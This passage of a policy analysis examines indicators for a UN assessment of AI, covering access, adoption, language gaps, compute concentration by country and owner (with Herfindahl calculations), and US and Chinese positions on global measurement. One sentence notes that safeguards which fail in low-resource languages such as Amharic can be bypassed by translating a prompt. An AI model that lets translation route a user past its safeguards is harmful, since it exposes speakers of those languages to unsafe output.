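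Capacity is the skills, data, infrastructure and institutions that help a country move from one stage to the next, and is not itself a stage. Realised benefit is broader than the last stage because it includes better health and learning even when they do not show up in economic statistics. The table gives one possible indicator for each of the four things an assessment might measure.

| | Possible indicator | Data source | What it would miss |
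|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Share of adults who are online and can afford an AI assistant that passes a test in their first language | Household surveys and language tests | Whether they use it |
| Adoption | Share of working-age people who used AI for work or study in the past week | Labour force surveys | Whether the work improved |
| Capacity | Share of public-sector AI systems that local evaluators tested before launch | Government registers and audits | Skills outside government |
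| Realised benefit | Extra patients treated, compared with similar places without AI | Trials and matched comparisons | Benefits that nobody studied |

These indicators can rank countries differently even for the same kind of programme. Suppose two countries introduce AI eye screening. The first screens 100,000 people and finds 5,000 who need treatment, but it has few clinics and treats only 1,000 of them. The second screens 40,000, finds 2,000 and treats 1,600. The first country is ahead on adoption and behind on patients treated. But if nurses in the second country would have found 1,500 of its 1,600 treated patients anyway, AI led to only 100 more people being treated there. If nobody was screening in the first country before, AI led to 1,000 more being treated, so the first country is ahead on the number of patients treated because of AI.

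To measure benefit, assessors need to estimate what would have happened without AI, which a simple count cannot provide. The Panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints and led them through the steps did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring version reduced this problem. An adoption indicator would have counted both groups of AI users as equally successful.

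### People offline, people using AI, and languages

About 2 billion people, or 24% of the world's population, were still offline in 2026, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), an article on the Panel's November brief on AI capacity. Inter Press Service reported that Guterres put the offline share at one third of humanity at the Shanghai conference. That is roughly 750 million more people. His figure is probably an older estimate, but even the most basic access indicator needs an agreed source and date.

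Boechat reports that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, against 16.2% in the Global South, but does not explain who measured this or how. Part of the gap must come from a lack of internet access. If 95% of working-age people were online in the North and 70% in the South, for example, the shares among people online would be about 30% and 23%, and the gap would shrink from 12.6 percentage points to about 7. Closing the part due to access requires cables and cheaper data, while closing the rest requires skills, suitable tools and a reason to use them. If an assessment published only the headline figures, ministers would not know which of these problems their country has.

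Whether a tool is suitable depends largely on language. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models on Hugging Face for 6,003 languages and found none for 2,171 (36%). Those languages account for a far smaller share of the world's people, since many have few speakers. Some of the worst gaps affect widely spoken languages that do have a few models. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers but only 10 models. Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, has only as many models as Breton, which has 200,000 speakers.

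Occhini and colleagues ranked the languages by number of models. From about 116th place down, the number falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^1.69, where k is the rank, so the language in 400th place has only about 31% as many models as the one in 200th. Above 116th place the decline is gentler, with an exponent of 0.89, and nearly all the languages are official languages of a state or an international body. Official backing therefore seems to matter a great deal. The number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation.

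English gained up to 50,000 models in one year, while the least-served languages gained about four a year on average. This difference overstates the inequality, because another English model helps hardly anyone, as Occhini and colleagues acknowledge. A first good model in Kwangali, a language spoken in Namibia, would probably improve access more than the next thousand in English.

The more serious problem is quality. A model's presence on Hugging Face shows only that someone made an effort, and a developer can list hundreds of languages that a model handles badly. Occhini and colleagues adopt the term "representation washing" for this. According to UNDP's *Mind your language*, Google's chief executive has claimed that Google Translate supports 249 languages, including 60 African ones. That number doesn't measure translation quality. The Panel cites a machine translation in Tigrinya, a language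 with 7 to 9 million speakers, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An access indicator based on a list of supported languages could count Tigrinya speakers as served.

### Why chips, models and trainees miss much of capacity

In a November 2026 brief on building AI capacity, the Panel found that counts of compute, models and training "tell only part of the story", in the words of the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI also determine whether a country can use it for its own purposes.

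Counting the AI chips each country owns misses what countries can do with rented ones. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel describes three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. A country with no AI chips can rent computing power and adapt an open model with carefully chosen local data, at modest cost. The Panel considers data and its governance the most reusable part of the system, and also the part that gets the least investment. A good collection of recorded speech in a local language could serve a clinic this year and a court or farm advice line the next. Ranking countries by chips would encourage finance ministers to buy chips rather than invest in data.

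Training figures have a different problem, which is that they depend on who is counted. At the Indian summit, Abdurrahman Habib of Saudi Arabia presented a 26-hour online course that teaches women about AI. According to Digital Watch, 29,000 women had registered and 6,000 from 86 countries had finished, with a completion rate of 89%. But 6,000 is 21% of 29,000. The 89% presumably refers to the women who started the course, about 6,700 of them, and many of the others may have been waiting for a place. An assessment could defensibly report 29,000, 6,000, 89% or 21%, but none of these figures would show whether the women used what they learned. Habib told the audience that the number of trainees was not what mattered.

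The same is true of institutions. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before a system goes into use. Counting bodies would make government oversight look more than twice as common as counting risk assessment requirements would. In its July report the Panel had already called capacity "undermeasured", because the standard frameworks count investments, training programmes and institutions. The Panel added that AI itself affects capacity. If doctors come to rely on a diagnostic tool and lose the skill to notice its errors, their country's capacity falls while its adoption figures rise.

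Funding may eventually depend on these measures. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing divides AI capacity into foundations, such as compute, data, models and skills, and enablers, meaning national strategies and international cooperation. It also sorts states into five tiers of AI maturity, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI that would raise $3 billion for basic capacity in developing countries, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported. By the Panel's figures, five American technology companies were investing more than that every two days in early 2026. If the fund used tiers like these to decide who gets help, the choice of measures would affect which countries received money, and they would have to compete for it because the fund is so small.

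### Who designs the readiness indexes

Several organisations already score how ready countries are for AI, and an assessment could use their work. Economists at the International Monetary Fund built the AI Preparedness Index, which scores 174 countries on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. It draws on existing statistics, which makes it cheap to produce and comparable across countries. But a government that thinks its score is unfair can do little about it, and the index measures the conditions for using AI well but not whether anyone uses it well.

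UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, designed its readiness method to help governments apply the ethics recommendation that its members adopted in 2021. The method covers law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and infrastructure. Governments take part in their own assessments, which produce country reports with no ranking. Davis and colleagues would not call the method an indicator, because it doesn't put countries in order. The lack of a ranking probably makes governments more willing to cooperate, but it also makes the results hard to combine into a global picture. A government that helps write its own assessment can also soften it somewhat.

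The Panel cites UNESCO's method and the newer OECD.AI Index to support its view that capacity has several dimensions. The OECD has 38 members, most of them rich, so countries that want the assessment to focus on the Global South may object to its standards whatever the index contains.

Occhini and colleagues' index, EQUATE, scores languages instead of countries. People in India speak about 456 languages, and a single national score can't show which of them AI leaves out. EQUATE combines 29 features covering existing AI resources, digital infrastructure and social and economic conditions, and the team weighted them using a survey of experts around the world. One of the strongest predictors of how many models a language has is whether a Bible translation exists, presumably because it gives developers a long text that they can match with versions in other languages. The team found 597 languages,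 mostly in Africa and Asia, that seem ready for AI but have fewer than three models or other language tools.

That is useful to anyone deciding where to spend money, though the team cautions that a language can be ready for AI without its speakers wanting it. EQUATE also shows how few people may be involved in choosing what a global assessment measures. Anna Korhonen of Cambridge, who co-authored the study, sits on the Panel, which cited it and used EQUATE for its world map of languages. This is not improper, since the Panel's job is to synthesise research and its members are researchers. But a government that disliked the map would have good reason to ask who else helped choose what it measured.

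### Vendors' numbers and the meaning of benefit

Critics of access indicators point out that an adoption target is also a sales target for AI companies. If the UN reported each year that the Global South was behind in using AI, companies could present their products as the solution, and governments might subscribe to tools that nobody needs. Companies also hold much of the data. OpenAI reports nearly a billion weekly users for ChatGPT, and several competitors report hundreds of millions, but no company publishes a total that can be compared across providers. The Panel warns readers to treat headline figures with caution because of "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI.

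This objection is right about company figures but much weaker against adoption indicators in general. National statisticians can survey people about what AI they use and what they use it for, without relying on a vendor. These surveys can count a free open model or a locally built crop adviser as well as a paid subscription. The Panel wants countries to update their statistical systems, and it wants AI developers to give them access to usage data in a form that protects privacy. But surveys cost money, and without help the poorest countries would be the most likely to end up with company estimates.

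Safety is another reason not to treat more use as better. The Panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. If use doubled in such a language and safeguards stayed the same, more people would be exposed to harm. One remedy would be to publish safety test results for each major language beside the adoption figures. This should also appeal to supporters of frontier-risk indicators, because anyone with a translation tool can bypass a safeguard that fails in Amharic.

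The objection that "benefit-sharing" has no agreed definition is harder to answer. It could mean cheap access, training, technology transfer, a share of profits, or better health and schools. If a company gives a country free use of a model that would normally cost $100 million a year, but pays no tax or wages there, a measure of the value of services received would record $100 million in shared benefits, while a measure of income would record nothing. China's promise of scientific goods looks generous by the first measure. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance would probably insist on something closer to the second, plus ownership. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* argues more broadly that deciding what counts as an AI opportunity is a political choice, however balanced the Panel tries to be.

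Supporters can reply that assessors can measure benefits without defining benefit-sharing. They could track extra patients treated, crop losses avoided or wages paid to data workers, each in its own unit, and let governments argue about the total. This seems workable for particular programmes, but it would not settle the separate and more bitter argument over whether the gains are shared fairly or what richer countries should contribute.

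Evidence of economic benefit is also weakest for the countries that matter most to this argument. The Panel found that economic studies of AI focus on the United States and Europe, on large firms and on formal jobs, and that nobody can yet say with confidence whether gains on individual tasks add up to gains for whole economies. Conservative forecasts have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while more optimistic ones have it raising economic output by 5% to 7%. There may be no usable estimate for a country where most people farm small plots or work informally. A first set of indicators could therefore report access and adoption for most of the world, but realised benefit only for the few places and sectors that have been studied well.

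## The case for measuring concentration of compute and control

Suppose every hospital in a country reads its X-rays with the same foreign AI system. The doctors all use it, local experts have tested it, and patients live longer. The country would score well on access, adoption, capacity and benefit. Then the supplier triples its price, drops the local language, or withdraws because its home government has banned the export. The hospitals have no say in these decisions, and the health ministry could not have seen the risk from any of the four measures.

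People who would put concentration first argue that whoever controls the chips, data centres and leading models decides who may use AI and on what terms. They want a global assessment to measure exposure to that control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts much of this argument. It warned that a country that depends on foreign models and cloud services can have plenty of AI to use but little say over what standards it meets, how it is safeguarded or whether it suits local needs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that access through foreign companies can come with conditions or end when geopolitics shifts.

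Worrying about concentration is different from wanting wider access. If a foreign company offered free subscriptions to a good model, people who want wider access would probably welcome the offer because more people could use the model. People worried about concentration would ask who could withdraw the offer, and might oppose it because local companies can't compete with a free product.

People with different aims make this argument. Competition authorities worry about what dominant suppliers do to prices and rivals. In July 2024, American, British and EU authorities jointly warned that a few companies could exploit their control of chips, computing power and other key inputs. Advocates of digital sovereignty care more about whether a state can enforce its own rules. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that whoever controls the computing power can ignore those rules when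 they matter most, unless the countries that wrote them have a fallback, such as a shared pool of compute.

For scholars and campaigners concerned with the Global South, the main issue is who has a say in decisions about AI. Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University argued in a TIME essay that the billions of people outside the United States and China should help decide what AI is for and how it is governed, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The Global Digital Justice Forum demands public computing power for a similar reason.

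Promoting competition and protecting national sovereignty can conflict. Five American cloud companies competing fiercely in Kenya might satisfy a competition authority but not an advocate of sovereignty, while a Kenyan state monopoly might satisfy only the advocate.

### What the figures cover

The Panel reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. A cluster is a large group of chips that can work together as one machine. Models are somewhat less concentrated. The Panel counted 59 notable models from the United States (55%), 35 from China (33%) and 13 from elsewhere (12%), and private companies produced 91% of them. But someone has to decide which models are notable, and the count gives a model with a billion users the same weight as one with a thousand.

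The compute shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of large AI clusters from company announcements and other public sources. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the country shares rest on 470 systems. They believe the distribution is still broadly representative, which is plausible for the American lead but less certain for China. Chinese owners stopped reporting to the Top500, a public list of supercomputers, in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds.

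Small countries face a different problem, which is that the dataset includes a system only if, when it starts up, it has at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 chips, so a new one needed roughly 2,000 similar chips to be included. A national university that bought 500 would not have changed its country's share.

The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The American systems in the dataset have about five times the computing power of the Chinese ones when measured in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for AI, and nearly eight times when measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. The second figure is higher because converting to H100 equivalents gives extra weight to chips that can do faster, less precise arithmetic.

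Newer estimates start from trade records instead of known clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share, including chips that China makes itself, at about 10%, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on less powerful chips.

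Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The United States is far ahead even with this uncertainty, but giving a single figure for China in an assessment would suggest more precision than the estimates have.

### Location, ownership and supply

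A country's share of the world's chips doesn't show how much control it has over them. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels: how much AI compute is located in a country, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

Suppose a country of 10 million people attracts data centres with 100,000 AI chips. If each chip is as powerful as an H100, the country has nearly five times the world average computing power per person. Measured by location, it looks independent, because all the chips are on its soil. But an American cloud company owns 70,000 of them, a Chinese one owns 25,000, and the national telephone company owns 5,000, so measured by ownership the country controls 5% of its compute. Measured by supply, its share is zero, because American and Chinese firms designed all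 the chips.

Each level matters in a different kind of crisis. If a ship cuts the country's undersea cables, its hospitals can still use the data centres at home, provided the software doesn't need a connection abroad. If the US government orders the American company to suspend the health ministry's account, having data centres at home won't help, and the ministry will have to manage with the telephone company's 5,000 chips and whatever the Chinese company will rent it. If foreign governments ban the sale of new chips, the old ones will keep running, but the country will fall behind. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the leading system would be about 16 times as powerful after three years.

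Lehdonvirta has compared countries that produce computing power with those that produce oil, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The comparison is useful, but cutoffs of oil and computing power take effect at different speeds. An oil embargo hurts when stocks run out, perhaps within months. A ban on new chips may take years to hurt, while a cloud company can close an account in minutes.

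Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined nine cloud companies with about 70% of the global market. The companies had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres, and 132 of these regions had AI chips. Those 132 were in just 33 countries, with Brazil the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI chips in a region owned by a domestic company. The study leaves out smaller local providers, so it probably understates domestic ownership somewhat.

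*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) found a similar result across 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment as a proxy for computing power. The estimate is a first attempt based on public data.

The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, and Chinese companies rent some abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) does not count that rented compute as Chinese. A full account of control would therefore have to measure use as well as ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of use for five large developers. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

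Governments that want more control over data centres, cloud services and chips face different drawbacks with each. Domestic data centres make supply more secure, but they also use local electricity, water and land. A domestic cloud company may charge more than a large foreign one. Almost no government can replace foreign chips, because TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading ones, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026).

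### One number for concentration

A global assessment could summarize concentration in one number, usually the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of all participants' shares. It ranges from near 0, when many participants have tiny shares, to 1, when one participant has everything.

For the Panel's compute shares, the United States contributes 0.75², or 0.5625, to the index and China contributes 0.15², or 0.0225, for a total of 0.585. The rest depends on how other countries divide the last 10%. A single country with all of it would add 0.01, while ten countries with 1% each would add 0.001. The index is therefore between 0.585 and 0.595, about the same as if 1.7 countries shared all the compute equally.

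The same calculation gives very different results for other definitions.

| Measure | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by country | United States, 20% | about 0.08 |
| Computing power, by owning company | Google, about 25% | about 0.12 |
| Computing power, by chip designer | Nvidia, over 60% | at least 0.36 |
| Notable models, by country | United States, 55% | 0.41 to 0.43 |
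| Computing power in known clusters, by country | United States, 75% | 0.585 to 0.595 |
| Leading AI chips, by manufacturer | TSMC, nearly all | close to 1 |

The top row uses the cloud census, which found 26 AI regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, and assumes that all countries other than the United States and China have equal numbers. Its value is so low because a region with a few thousand chips counts as much as one with a million. The row for owning companies uses Epoch AI's estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It assumes that the four companies other than Google hold equal amounts and that all other owners are small.

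American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. Ownership of compute looks only moderately concentrated by company, at 0.12, but extremely concentrated by country, at 0.59, because all five of the largest owners are American. A delegate could accurately quote the first figure to play down the problem or the second to stress it.

The index also doesn't show which country leads. It would be the same if China had 75% and the United States 15%, instead of the reverse. It barely reflects the countries that worry most about being left out, since it differs by only 0.01 between one country holding the last 10% and 190 countries sharing it. If Africa's compute rose tenfold from a very small base, the index would barely move. The index also doesn't measure amounts. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a country whose share stayed the same ended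 up with about three times as much compute.

Gaps in the data make the index less precise than its three decimal places suggest. If China had twice as much compute as the known clusters show, the American share would fall to 65% and the index to about 0.50. Changing the dataset can also create a false trend. Epoch AI's newer shares of 72%, 10% and 18% give an index between 0.53 and 0.56, which is lower than the Panel's figures give, but the two sources count different things. In an index of new compute for the first half of 2026, the American share alone would contribute 0.61.

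All these numbers are proxies for what a country could do if a supplier cut it off. A more direct indicator would be the share of essential public services that could move to another supplier within, say, three months. Brookings (2026) recommends a policy close to this, in which countries map their dependencies layer by layer, diversify their suppliers and make systems portable, because full independence is not practical. A country with two rival suppliers and a tested plan for switching could be safer than one that owns a data centre full of ageing chips. This indicator would be harder to measure, though, because governments would have to test their switching plans and admit any failures.

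### Who would want which version

No government seems to have stated a preference among these measures, so their likely positions are an inference from their interests and wider policies.

The United States has used the concentration of compute as leverage. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced compute to adversaries and pressing allies to adopt matching controls, according to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that a shortage of chips has increased American leverage. A government that values this leverage has little reason to want the UN to present concentration as a problem every year. If it had to accept a measure, it might prefer one that counts compute by location rather than by owner, because the many data centres that American companies run abroad would then count as other countries' compute.

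China would probably welcome a figure that drew attention to American dominance and export controls. It could count chips to look stronger, or computing power to make the controls look more harmful. But it might not want to supply the data, judging by its companies' withdrawal from the Top500. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also run cloud services abroad, so a measure of ownership could show that some developing countries depend on China.

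Chip suppliers profit most when compute is measured by location, since a country can raise its score just by buying chips and installing them. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has said that every country needs sovereign AI, and Tech Policy Press describes the result as "sovereignty as a service". Stanford HAI examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. It found that their products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange a country's dependence. Nvidia would have less to gain from a measure by supplier, because it would rank first.

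Countries that hope to host data centres would probably favour measuring compute by location for similar reasons. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Their scores would rise as soon as the data centres opened, but might hardly rise at all if the indicator measured ownership or supply. But *The Compute Hierarchy*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory, argues that AI inequality is about structural power over compute, and that middle powers have a narrowing path to autonomy.

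The European Union might prefer to measure ownership. Tech Policy Press reports that the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter demands for European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure. Europe has cloud companies that could benefit from such a measure but no rival to Nvidia.

### Whether concentration makes oversight easier

Someone who fears frontier AI above all may prefer to keep compute in a few hands. If five companies own 71% of it, inspectors could cover that share with five agreements, whereas they would need 710 if a thousand equally large companies owned all the compute. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* suggests that the companies that operate data centres could also keep records, check what AI developers say about their use of compute, and enforce rules. Export controls on chips depend on concentration too, because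 a ban by one government has little effect if buyers can go to twenty other suppliers. The Panel found that developers who keep their models closed have the greatest ability to prevent misuse, although it considered even their efforts insufficient.

Critics can reply that concentration makes oversight easier mainly for governments with legal power over the companies. An American regulator can compel an American cloud company to open its records, but a Kenyan regulator may have to request access. The companies might also use their size to influence their regulators, and the Panel lists regulatory capture among the dangers of concentration. A faulty safeguard at a dominant company would also affect far more users than the same fault at a small one.

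There is some evidence that the concentration of computing power in private companies has made AI harder for governments to monitor. In the data Pilz and colleagues collected, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments used to own most of the leading machines and knew what was in them. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments now increasingly lack data even on the AI infrastructure in their own countries, because companies are less open.

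The objection is correct that a few owners would be easier to inspect than many, but concentration doesn't ensure that anyone inspects them or that other countries see the results. The objection is an argument against spreading compute out, not against measuring where it is. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them, and advocates of sovereignty want the same information. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report their largest systems and total capacity, and that better data on other countries' compute might help verify future agreements on AI. The two sides would still disagree about whether a falling index was good news, so an assessment would have to publish the figures without a target to win the support of both.

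## The case against a common global set of indicators

Some people would object even to figures published without a target. Their sovereignty argument is that a UN scorecard would turn into pressure on governments to regulate AI. Their methodological argument is that relying on numbers hides the judgements behind them, favours whatever someone already counts, and encourages cheating. One can accept either argument without the other. The US government makes the sovereignty argument most forcefully but readily quotes AI statistics, while many scholars who distrust global indicators want more AI regulation.

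### How a scorecard could become pressure

The UN can't make a country regulate AI by publishing a table, so any pressure would be indirect. Suppose the UN reported every year what share of each country's leading AI developers let outsiders check their safeguards, and the American figure was 20%. Even if nobody had said 20% was too low, journalists would compare it with last year's figure, opposition politicians would ask why it wasn't higher, and a UN resolution might encourage states to raise it. After a few years, a government that had never agreed to make such checks compulsory would have to explain why it hadn't.

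The United States has itself used a ranking to put pressure on other countries. Countries in the lowest tier of its human trafficking ranking can lose some kinds of American aid. American officials therefore have good reason to expect that someone else's ranking would affect their own country.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has called it a misrepresentation to say that the UN is getting into regulating AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He said regulation stays with sovereign jurisdictions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the UN is about to write AI laws, but it doesn't address gradual pressure, which requires neither laws nor recommendations. Those who make the sovereignty argument still have to explain why that pressure would be bad. Their argument is most convincing when an indicator is based on a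 contested policy, such as compulsory outside checks, and much less so when it measures how many people are offline.

### The American record

The US government has come closest to stating a view on global indicators in its rejection of the Sustainable Development Goals, which have more than 230 of them. In March 2025 an American diplomat, Edward Heartney, told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the goals, calling them part of a programme of "soft global governance" that was inconsistent with American sovereignty. He was explaining a vote against a resolution to create an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, which passed by 162 votes to 3. The goals are not legally binding and countries report on them voluntarily, so Heartney was objecting to soft pressure of the kind an AI scorecard might create. His government would probably oppose a UN set of AI indicators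 too, though it does not appear to have said so.

The American position on AI itself hardened over several months. The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the United States called for a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. It could presumably have forced a vote on the Panel too. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In a statement to the Assembly's disarmament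 committee that autumn, the United States called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

The General Assembly voted on the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, at the request of the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not record a vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to a Russian member who, it said, manages a leading state-owned bank. The American representative said she spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

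The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she also said in her statement that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Unlike the worry about regulation, this one concerns who would design the measures. Two of the Panel's members are American and two are Chinese.

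Kratsios repeated the position that month in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance "must be local", complained that the UN Dialogue maintained an atmosphere of fear, and dismissed "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". But he also warned that developing countries were falling behind in adopting AI, and announced loans and technical volunteers to help them buy American systems. The US government seems to share the concern behind access indicators, though it would rather address it through exports than through the UN.

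American doubts about the UN's role predate the Trump administration. Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* describes a confidential paper in which the Biden administration called it "premature" to create new UN mechanisms for AI. The Trump administration has still taken some part in international discussions. It endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the Indian summit and sent a White House adviser to speak at the Dialogue in Geneva. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said in June that the administration was talking to other countries about identifying "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, that were worth coordinating on (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating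 on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). Someone would have to define and probably count those harms, but Helberg said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

### The talks with China

In the second half of 2026 the US government became more willing to discuss AI risks with China, but not to have the UN track them. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying China wouldn't pause (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By 16 September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Chinese officials (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). That month the two governments held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and another round of talks in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up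 a new AI safety*, 2026).

Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Anadolu Agency's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026). Ten days later he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

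Between those two statements, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow regulation that stifled AI. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he meant. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says "globalist regulation". He was rejecting strong rules from the UN in either case, and strong rules at home as well if he said "robust".

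An incident channel, like an incident indicator, needs a definition of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the two governments had published no threshold and had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They don't even use the same name for the technology. The American announcement refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", a term Trump prefers, and the Chinese one to AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com.

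China also has reasons to be wary of measures designed by others. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress reported, China's state broadcaster published a post in which it called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition and demanded that any rules bind American companies equally. A Chinese official could raise both points against a UN table of dangerous capabilities, especially if American companies had designed the tests.

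### What the designers of an indicator leave out

*The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), by Sally Engle Merry, makes the methodological argument most fully. Merry, an anthropologist who co-wrote the earlier work on indicators as a means of governing, followed how global measures of violence against women, human trafficking and human rights were made. She mainly argued that numbers look objective because readers see only the result, not the meetings in which a few people decided what the problem was and how to count it.

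Merry described two kinds of inertia in those meetings. Expertise inertia means that people who have designed indicators before tend to design the next ones, since they have the skills and know the procedure, and newcomers struggle to change an existing framework. Data inertia means that designers prefer measures for which data already exist, because new surveys are slow and expensive. A problem that nobody has counted therefore stays out of the new indicators, and because it is left out, there is little money to start counting it.

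Merry's trafficking case shows how this can affect policy. The American ranking relies heavily on prosecutions and convictions because police and courts keep records of them. A government can improve its standing by arresting more people. It may get less credit for making migrant workers harder to exploit, for example by letting them change employers, because the results are harder to count. Merry thought the available numbers had helped to define trafficking as a problem for the police.

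An AI assessment would probably have both kinds of inertia. The Panel works from existing research, and researchers have plenty of data on chips, benchmark scores and models on public websites. They have much less on what data workers earn, or on how often an AI system's mistake leads a clerk to wrongly refuse someone a benefit. Merry wanted to keep indicators, but to use them together with detailed qualitative work and treat them as one kind of knowledge among several.

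Her critique also applies, at least in part, to the alternatives. Report writers also decide in private what the problem is, and a sentence such as "risks are growing in some regions" is harder to check than a figure with a published method. The case for words over numbers is strongest where people don't agree on what to count, as in much of AI. Participants at a February 2026 meeting of diplomats and experts saw the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

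### How the Doing Business index ended

The World Bank's Doing Business index is the best-documented case of pressure on a global ranking. From the early 2000s the Bank measured how easy it was to run a business under each country's rules, and by the end it covered 190 economies and ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes. It put each measurement on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (worst − country's value) / (worst − best)

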